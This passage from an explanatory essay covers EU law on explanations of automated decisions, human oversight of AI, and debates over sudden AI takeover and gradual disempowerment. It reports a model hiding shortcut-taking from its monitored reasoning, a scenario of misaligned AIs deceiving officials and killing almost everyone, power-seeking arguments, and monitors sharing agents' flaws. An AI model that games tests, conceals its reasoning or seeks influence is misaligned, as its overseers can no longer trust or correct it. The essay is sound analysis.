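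A company could try to escape these duties by splitting the work with another. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions. The lender could not have helped her much either, because banks generally don't know how an agency calculated the scores they buy.

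The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that an agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The German court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. After this ruling, a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having a clerk at another firm sign the refusal.

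However, the ruling also means that better human review can weaken the right to an explanation under the GDPR. If the officials in a benefits office read the files and overrule the score in a third of cases, the score no longer settles the matter. The decision is then probably not "solely" automated, and the claimant may lose her rights under Article 22, along with the explanation that goes with them.

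In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman called CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

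The CJEU decided that CK was entitled to an intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, and it cannot refuse on the grounds that the calculation is too complicated to explain. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A similar rule in Wisconsin would at least have let Eric Loomis's judge see the secret COMPAS weights.

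A court-appointed expert in Vienna wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the scores the same formula gave other people in the six months before and after hers. Somebody could use those to check whether the agency's explanation was true. CK would need a specialist to do this, because she could not read the formula and could not verify a short explanation even if she understood it. The CJEU left the verification to regulators and courts, which is sensible but slow. CK won a final judgment in October 2019 that the agency owed her a better explanation, but more than five years later she was still in court trying to get it, which is longer than most people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract.

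The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, fills part of the gap that Article 22 leaves. Its Article 86 covers decisions based on output from most of the "high-risk" systems listed in an annex, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits or score credit. The affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so a benefits claimant keeps this right even if the official handling her claim often overrules the system's score. But an office could arguably satisfy Article 86 by writing that a high score prompted an investigation, which found undeclared income, without explaining what had raised the score.

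The right probably has little practical effect yet. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them in July, citing delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that enforce the Act. According to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European association, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for benefits and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* notes that the amendment also added two prohibited practices.

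Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk obligations, so a lawyer could argue that it took effect on the original date. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and until December 2027 offices do not have to keep the records or train the overseers needed for a useful explanation. A claimant who invokes the article before then will probably face a dispute about whether it applies.

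### A refused loan and the smallest change

The CJEU suggested that in a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the facts that would have produced a different decision. A programmer can find that change without understanding the model, even a neural network with millions of weights, by altering the inputs and running the model again until the answer changes.

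Suppose a lender uses the following formula and lends to anyone who scores at least 380:

score = 300 + (5 × income in thousands of euros) + (8 × years at current address) − (40 × missed payments) − (60 if the applicant lives in a listed postcode)

A lender refuses an applicant because her score of 356 is 24 points too low. Any one of four changes would have got her the loan.

| | Her details | Points | Change that would be enough by itself |
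|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 300 | |
| Income | €28,000 | +140 | €32,800 |
| Years at address | 2 | +16 | 5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −40 | 0 |
| Listed postcode | Yes | −60 | No |
| Total | | 356 | |

To pick the smallest change, the lender needs a way to compare euros with years. Wachter and colleagues treat this as a minimisation problem. Let *x* be her real application, *x′* an altered one, *f* the model and *y* the score she needs. The program looks for the *x′* that makes this sum as small as possible:

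λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term is large if the altered application's score is far from the target, and the second is large if the altered application differs a lot from the real one. The program raises λ, the weight on the first term, until the score is close enough to the target. To calculate the distance *d*, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the typical spread of that fact among applicants. If incomes typically differ from the middle value by €12,000 and time at an address by four years, then an extra €4,800 counts as 0.4 and three extra years count as 0.75. One missed payment counts as 1 if the typical spread is one. The postcode has no natural spread, so somebody has to decide how much a change of postcode counts. If they decide it counts as a large change, the income change is the smallest, and the lender writes that the applicant would have received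 the loan had she earned €32,800 instead of €28,000.

She can use that sentence. If she actually earns €33,000 and somebody mistyped her payslip, she has grounds to contest the refusal. If the lender has her income right, she learns, without needing any statistics, how far short she fell.

The sentence is true, but it doesn't tell her that she lost 60 points because of her postcode, when she was only 24 short. If she lived one street away, outside the listed area, she would have got the loan with an income as low as €20,800. Where postcode correlates closely with ethnic origin, she may have a discrimination claim that she will never hear about. The CJEU requires that people be able to tell which of their data a company used. This would help her a little, because the company would have to list her postcode, but the list would not show how much each item counted.

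The sentence is also true only if everything else stays the same. Suppose she finds a job that pays €32,800 and moves to a flat closer to it in the same area. She loses the 16 points for her two years at the old address and scores 364, so the lender refuses her again.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which would solve part of the problem, but the lender still chooses which ones to send and has little reason to start with the one about the postcode. An ombudsman who could run the model on invented applicants would quickly find the postcode effect by changing only the address. Counterfactuals therefore give an applicant some control over her own case, but somebody has to be able to compare many cases to control the rule.

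### Whether a model's stated reasons can be trusted

A language model will give reasons for its answers when asked, but those reasons may not describe how it reached the answers. The model that added 36 and 59, for example, used one method and described another. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this more directly in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for their choice that almost never mentioned the pattern.

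Turpin and colleagues detected this by changing one feature of the prompt and watching the answer change, the same method as in the loan example. A benefits office that suspects a model is using nationality, as the Dutch model did, could likewise change the nationality in a few hundred files and count how many recommendations change, whatever reasons the model gives.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. This works only while the reasoning mentions what the model is doing, and training can accidentally make it stop doing so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a trick that earns a good grade without doing the task properly, such as writing a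 program that passes the tests but doesn't work.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 per cent, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459.

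Google also examined a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was hidden from the grader. Mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same in that run, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often. The run was small and did not produce a production model. The penalized model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning had become less informative but not useless.

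The same could plausibly happen with explanations written for the public. A benefits agency might train a model on feedback from its lawyers, who mark down every explanation that mentions a claimant's birthplace. The model might then stop using the birthplace, or it might only stop mentioning it, and the lawyers could not tell which from the explanations. Looking inside the model would not reliably settle this either, because the methods for doing so can mislead people who use them incorrectly, as Bengio and colleagues report. For now, a stated reason is best treated as a claim to check against the claimant's file and the model's behaviour on altered files.

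### What happens when people check the machine

A human reviewer could in principle do that checking, but people tend to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. Research in aviation and similar work, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, found that people overlook problems the automated system fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong.

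Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) studied what makes reviewers more likely to accept an AI system's mistakes in *Bias in the Loop*, a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants. Participants checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system in a data annotation task. The researchers varied the quality of the first three suggestions, whether participants had to correct the errors they spotted, and whether good performance earned extra pay. Participants who had to correct errors let more wrong suggestions through. An official who needs a supervisor's signature to overrule a score has the same reason to accept it, because disagreeing takes extra work.

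People who liked AI also caught fewer errors than people who were sceptical of it, and this attitude predicted performance better than age, education or other personal characteristics. This finding is weaker evidence than the result about corrections, because researchers can't assign attitudes at random and sceptics may differ in other ways. The participants were also doing a short task for a study. An official who knows that a family's rent depends on the answer may take more care, or may take less after reviewing hundreds of files.

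Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to review well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool to mark suspicious spots on the screen. They compared examinations done *without* the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the tool was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards.

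Bengio and colleagues describe this as a fall of about 6 per cent, but it was 6 percentage points, which means the doctors found adenomas in about 21 per cent fewer patients than before. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the result is rather worrying if the tool caused it.

It is not certain that using AI made the doctors less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random to work with or without AI. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, a total of 1,382 including those with AI, and busier doctors may find less. The effect also appeared surprisingly fast for a loss of skill. Perhaps the doctors had become used to having a tool help them check the screen, in which case they might recover after a few weeks without it. Under either explanation, they would be a less reliable check on the tool in the meantime.

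Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people resist wrong advice from an AI. Participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with the AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept its recommendation whether or not it was correct. A fluent argument can apparently persuade a reviewer who has no separate way to check it, so combining explanations with human review does not automatically work better than either alone.

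### Oversight rules and reviews that work

Article 14 of the AI Act partly reflects this research. It requires providers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. But requiring officials to be aware of automation bias may not make them less biased.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies from several countries. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some called for officials to use their own discretion, and others required meaningful human involvement. Green argued that the evidence gives little reason to think people can provide the oversight these policies require. He also thought the policies cause harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by saying that a person always makes the final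 decision, and when something goes wrong, that person is blamed rather than whoever bought the software.

Green proposes instead that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the agency's case. This process would address flaws in the method itself, which even an excellent reviewer cannot fix because she sees one file at a time. Similarly, Robodebt's victims could win their appeals while the method stayed in use.

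Green is right that legislators have mostly assumed oversight works, but people can catch a machine's mistakes under some conditions. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A model gives each report a risk score, and for some time a technical fault caused the system to display wrong scores in some cases. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and found that workers went against the displayed score more often when it was wrong than when it was right, even where overruling it needed a supervisor's approval.

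They still followed many wrong scores, and this was one office with one kind of fault. But their working conditions explain much of why they caught others. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had formed a view of the case independently of the model. The Dutch officials had only a high score to start from, so even a conscientious official could hardly notice that it was mistaken.

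A broader review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) reached a similar conclusion. It combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI and found that, on average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The pair tended to outperform both when the person was better alone, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since then, so an unaided person probably outperforms it on fewer tasks today. Where the AI is better, accuracy is a poor argument for having a human reviewer, although a claimant may still need someone who can hear facts missing from the file and has the authority to act on them.

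Bengio and colleagues list several ways to improve review. Organisations can tell staff accurately how well a system performs, hold them more accountable for their decisions, and design the work so that they must think slowly before accepting a suggestion. They can also run "reliance drills", which test whether staff depend on the machine too much. Airports already run a similar test by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and recording which screeners notice.

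A benefits office could copy the idea cheaply. It would add 100 closed files with deliberately wrong scores to the officials' normal work and count how many they overrule, making sure the test harms no real claimant. It would also include files with correct scores, because otherwise an official who overruled everything would appear to perform perfectly. If the officials catch 80 of the wrong scores and leave most of the correct ones alone, the minister has some evidence that the review works. If they catch only 10, she knows that the model is in effect making the decisions and that an official's signature on the letter does not justify continuing to use it.

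## Arguments that humans could lose control to networks of AI systems

A minister who finds that her officials approve nearly all of a model's scores can withdraw the model, because her office worked without one before and could do so again. People who hold the long-term framing think society as a whole could lose the option of withdrawing AI, and they have two main arguments. In the first, AI systems that plan and do research better than people take control within a few years, before anybody can respond. In the second, institutions pass their work to AI one task at a time until they can run without people, and then gradually stop serving people, without any AI system seizing control. The arguments share few premises, so an objection that defeats one may not affect the other.

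### A sudden takeover

In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the case for an AI takeover into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six hold. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) treats this as a leading version of the argument and then argues against it.

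| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable price, powerful AI systems that plan and act | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
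| This grows until humanity as a whole is disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These probabilities are personal judgements, and in 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Doubling only his original probability for the third premise also gives about 10 per cent. The first two premises look much more likely now that companies sell AI agents, so most of the disagreement is about the premises in the middle of the table.

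Carlsmith's premises do not cover how fast any of this would happen. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do research faster still. The group does not expect a single dramatic jump, but argues that continuous progress can still be steep enough to be dangerous.

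Suppose that AI doubles the speed of AI research in 12 months, and that each further doubling takes half as long as the one before. After a year, research runs at twice its original speed, and a government might well notice and start considering a response. Before the end of the second year, research runs at 32 times its original speed. If each doubling instead took longer than the last, because the easy discoveries had run out, the government would have plenty of time to respond. Nobody knows which pattern is right, and much of the case for a sudden takeover depends on it.

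The group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a fictional American company that uses its own models for research and discovers that one of them is misaligned. In one ending, the company keeps using the model, which designs a successor to serve its own aims. Officials and generals come to rely on the successor's advice, and the successor secretly makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. The two AIs then release a biological weapon that kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the company restricts the misaligned model in time, and fairly mediocre controls help humanity survive.

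### Whether AI systems would seek that much power

Money, computing power and not being switched off would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence, and Carlsmith's fourth premise relies on it. Thorstad finds three claims in it: power would help most agents reach their goals, most agents would therefore pursue it, and they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. A takeover would require the third claim to be true, but most arguments support only the first. Thorstad points out that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

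The argument that humans could lose control to networks of AI systems requires more than misalignment. A system that slightly overvalued green tea, for example, would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. The argument requires a system whose goals give very little weight to human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that it outweighs everything.

Researchers have produced systems with the wrong goals. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when placed somewhere with many keys. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this is a general problem, because developers grow AI systems through training and cannot choose the goals that result. Thorstad answers that the examples come from very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it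 were superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence of how it would act, because it shows only that the model can say what a decent person would say. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explained why training might not reveal the difference. A system that sought influence would also perform well in training, because that is how it would get deployed. Christiano also saw some grounds for hope, because developers improve successful models gradually, and a model might develop roughly the right goals before it was capable of pretending to have them. He did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. The incidents of 2026, in which models broke into outside companies' systems during tests,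 involved recklessness more than a desire for power.

Alexander Turner and colleagues took a mathematical approach in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*M*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *M*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. Subtracting *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, leaves what the agent could still gain. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each is. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. A state therefore has a lot of power if it is a good starting point for many different goals.

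Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options usually have more power in this sense, and that keeping options open is usually the best choice. In a simple case, an agent can either shut down or enter a room with three places to stay, and it cares only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes. Shutdown comes first in six of them, so the other 18, or three-quarters of the possible goals, favour avoiding shutdown.

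Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does something like counting sheep. With nine dream states and three places in the room, a dream state comes first in three-quarters of the rankings. If most agents would therefore choose to count sheep, developers have an easy remedy. But a clever agent might see that the dreams are all much the same, in which case counting states does not reliably predict its behaviour.

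Thorstad's objection to the theorem as an argument for takeover is a good one. Developers do not draw a system's goals at random from every possible ranking, so the proof provides little evidence about which goals training produces. But the objection doesn't show that training produces safe goals either, so the fourth premise remains an empirical question.

### Controlling many systems at once

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people can stop AI systems from gaining too much power, even if some seek it. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. A company can audit a very capable system before using it, monitor it afterwards, limit its access to what its task requires, and install circuit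 breakers that halt it when something goes wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect institutions to filter out dangerous systems long before anyone uses them for important work. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be taken out of service for repair the same day. They regard a system's deception of its testers as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining the system's internals and using other AI to detect deception.

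The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI remains close to human ability, because they buy time. It compares relying on them beyond that point to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. The password will stop an ordinary criminal, but a sufficiently determined state agency will find another way in.

The comparison is apt only if AI can greatly outperform people who have AI tools of their own, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction has held so far, but narrowly. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots, though the professionals had been well ahead in spring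 2025. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind because people often give to charity willingly.

Networks of AI systems make human control harder even if no single system is very clever. No official can read millions of messages between agents, so the monitors have to be AI systems too. *What failure looks like* suggests that the pressures that produce influence-seeking systems could also affect the monitors. If one company's model is used for both the agents and their monitors, a flaw that makes an agent misbehave may also make a monitor overlook the misbehavior.

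Sharing a model also makes failures more likely to happen together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals rely on AI systems, and each system has a 1 per cent chance of failing during a cyberattack. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals lose their systems and the others can take their patients. If all the hospitals use the same model and share its weakness, there is a 99 per cent chance that no system fails and a 1 per cent chance that they all do. The average is ten failures in both cases, but if all the systems fail at once, there may be nowhere to send the patients.

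Christiano thought a takeover might begin with a correlated failure like this, probably during a war or natural disaster. Systems that had behaved well because good behaviour brought them influence would no longer have a reason to. Nobody would have chosen the outcome, and it would be hard to hold anyone responsible. Each hospital's managers bought a model with an excellent record, its supplier passed every test regulators required, and no regulator was responsible for overseeing the models in combination.

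### Gradual disempowerment

The other half of Christiano's essay anticipated the gradual argument. He observed that trial and error works much better for goals that are easy to measure. A police force can use it to reduce *reported* crime more easily than crime itself, and a company can find out which message persuades a customer more easily than which one helps her. AI will widen this gap by trying far more strategies. A benefits office that told an AI system to reduce appeals might get better decisions at first, and later forms that discouraged people from appealing. Christiano expected people to correct such problems for a while, until the corrections became too complicated to manage without AI.

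Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop this into an argument that holds even if no AI system seeks power. They start from the claim that the economy, culture and states serve human interests fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because the systems need them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour. A company that sells coffee needs customers with wages, and workers to grow, ship and pour it, so it has to offer something to both.

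The next premise is that AI could remove this dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others, but AI might eventually do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which wages rise, because people become more productive at the tasks that remain, and then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, rising wages would be poor evidence that wages will stay high.

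Competition then discourages anyone from limiting their use of AI. A firm whose managers review every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide, and a country that keeps human officers fears a rival that does not. Expectations can speed up automation. If students believe that AI will soon do casework, fewer of them train as caseworkers, and the benefits office has to automate because it can't find staff.

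Culture has always depended on people to spread ideas, so an idea that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most cultural content. As a small early example, they cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality, called Sydney, that nobody had designed. Users posted their conversations, newspapers reported them, and the reports entered the training data of later models. A few lines of text could then produce similar behaviour in a model from another company, though the harm was slight.

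States depend on taxpayers, on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and on officials who apply the law with some discretion. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could replace all of them. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to obtain land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can pay more. Relative disempowerment seems much easier to reach, because absolute disempowerment requires AI activity to crowd out human needs on a huge scale.

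### A state that lives on AI profits

A hypothetical country can illustrate how losses in one system might spread to the others. Its government raises €100 billion a year, with €80 billion from taxes on people's wages and spending and €20 billion from taxes on company profits. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work, and the government raises €200 billion a year, with €40 billion from people and €160 billion from the profits of AI companies. It pays every citizen a generous income, and most are better off than before.

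A month-long general strike would now cost the government less than 2 per cent of its annual revenue, down from nearly 7 per cent, and would no longer stop the trains. If companies moved a tenth of their profits abroad, the government would lose 8 per cent of its revenue, up from 2 per cent. A minister who wants companies to keep human staff who can overrule AI therefore has a strong reason to drop the idea when the companies object.

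The change then reaches culture. Most people get their news through AI assistants run by the same companies. The companies can influence voters without lying, by testing thousands of true messages about jobs and growth and sending each voter the one that makes her least keen on regulation. A candidate who promises higher payments and no new rules wins the election. Without new rules, companies automate more of the remaining work, and the €40 billion from people shrinks further.

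Kulveit and colleagues call one part of this a shifted burden. The government solved the economic problem by paying people an income, but they now depend on the government just when it depends less on them. No system in the chain malfunctioned, and each person acted within their role. The minister protected public revenue, the companies' managers served their shareholders, and the voters chose the candidate they preferred. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with many actors and no single defining event, so an investigator would have no obvious place to begin.

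The best evidence for the chain comes from "rentier states", which rely on income from sources such as oil rather than on taxes from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as examples of governments that are less responsive to the public. But political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it kept them.

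Pensioners are another problem for the argument. They do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. A defender can reply that workers support pensions because they expect to grow old themselves, and that even an oil state needs human police and civil servants. No state has ever managed without people altogether, so history can't show whether such a state would abandon them, and it offers little direct support for the prediction that it would. Norway's case suggests that much depends on how strong a country's institutions are before the oil money arrives.

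### How much slow adoption helps

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors brought little visible gain in productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most relied on statistical methods several decades old. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

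They also expect people to move into new work as AI takes over their old work. A growing share of jobs would consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. This contradicts the premise that institutions will stop needing people.

The AI Futures Project replies that the pace of adoption will depend on the most aggressive users rather than on cautious hospitals and courts. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Hospitals take years to approve a prediction tool, but doctors can use ChatGPT without approval. The group also thinks a takeover requires adoption only in AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and can use a new model on the day they finish it.

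Both sides have good figures, but some measure the share of people who have tried AI and others measure the share of work it does. The share of work matters much more for the gradual argument, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT one question a week counts as a user even though the hospital needs her as much as before. The 2024 estimate of that share is too old to show what it is today.

Slow adoption is also a much better objection to the argument that humans could lose control suddenly than to the argument that they could lose it gradually. If adoption takes forty years, people have a long time to notice and stop a misaligned system, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on AI spreading quickly. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply published on LessWrong, makes the related point that gradual early effects do not show that a technology will keep behaving like earlier ones.

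*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. This is a fair criticism of the later stages, which need AI that can replace nearly all human work. The early stages depend less on further progress, since companies could spend years finding new uses for the models they already have.

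Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) update the slow-adoption view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take the possibility of AI automating its own research seriously enough to test it. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. The three also describe a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. These results count against the idea that AI can already carry out the whole research process, but they come from systems that companies replace every few months.

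They still believe that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects, but they want to speed up some of that change, for instance by making drug trials more efficient. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. These aims are reasonable, but they illustrate why Kulveit and colleagues doubt that delays will last, because someone usually benefits from removing them, and often the public does too. The two camps have found enough agreement to write a joint statement, but they still disagree about whether the delays will last.

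### Competition and regulation

The gradual argument would be much weaker if governments could stop cautious companies from losing out to their competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor list many industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. Regulators ended this by making companies bear the cost of accidents. Self-driving cars are a recent example. Waymo had a strong safety culture and leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

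Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media turned out differently. Companies competed to recommend more addictive content, regulators acted slowly, and researchers still disagree about how much harm the companies caused. It is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm made a country angrier than to establish which car failed in a crash, which investigators can usually do.

Gradual disempowerment, like the harms of social media, would be harder to trace to a particular event or company than a car crash is. For example, if a government became less responsive to voters because it relied less on taxing them, nobody could identify the day this happened or the company that caused it. Regulation therefore seems likely to work better against individual dangerous systems than against the combined effect of many safe ones.

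Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a country that adopts unsafe AI mostly harms itself, so countries have no clear reason to race each other. They compare this to nuclear power, where there was no arms race because accidents frightened the people living nearby. But their analysis leaves out military AI, so it doesn't address military competition, which Kulveit and colleagues consider one of the strongest reasons for states to hand over decisions to AI.

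Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the other side that a rule requiring a person to approve every AI decision will usually turn the person into "a rubber stamp" or lose out to a less safe alternative. They rely instead on audits, monitoring and limits on access, which allow one person to supervise many decisions. Those measures can keep an AI system doing what its operator wants, but they do much less to make the operator care what the public wants, which is the problem in the tax example.

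### Whether voters and owners would act in time

A natural objection is that people would notice. If millions of workers lost their jobs, they would demand that politicians act, and the public could vote for limits on AI while its votes still counted. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the more basic idea that advanced AI will bring a bureaucracy without people. If they are right, voters will always have officials to hold to account.

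Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing the problem may not lead to action. People might be getting richer, making it unclear whether anything is wrong, while the companies that benefit from AI use their wealth to influence elections and public opinion. *What failure looks like* suggests there may never be a moment when most people agree things have gone badly. Some countries might slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily, discouraging others from following.

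The Robodebt and Dutch childcare scandals offer evidence for both sides. Both practices continued for years after people noticed the harm, but both ended, partly because lawyers, journalists and courts could work without the faulty systems. According to the gradual argument, AI would eventually weaken these institutions too. Even if it did, people would first have time to see some of the damage while they still had the means to respond, and Kulveit and colleagues don't show that they would fail to respond.

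Owners might also resist, since human shareholders could dismiss managers and change what companies do even if the companies no longer needed workers. Christiano imagined investors who own ever more valuable shares but rely on AI advisers that manipulate them into believing they have an effect on the world. This scenario requires the advisers to be misaligned or to serve somebody else, an assumption the gradual argument was supposed to avoid. If the owners did keep control, most people would own too little to share in it, and they would have lost control to other people rather than to AI.

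Acting late would be difficult. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world in which people have delegated work to 100 billion AI "employees". The AI workforce is much more powerful than the humans, who have no other way to get the work done. If the AI systems are counted as people, almost everyone doing any work would oppose going back to the way things were.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that handing authority to AI becomes permanent disempowerment only if people lose every realistic way of taking it back. A country that could return its benefits office to human caseworkers within a month has delegated a great deal but kept control. If the caseworkers have retired, nobody has trained replacements and only software can follow the rules, even a unanimous vote in parliament to bring people back would make no difference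 to claimants for years.

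## Whether unexplained decisions lead to losing control over society

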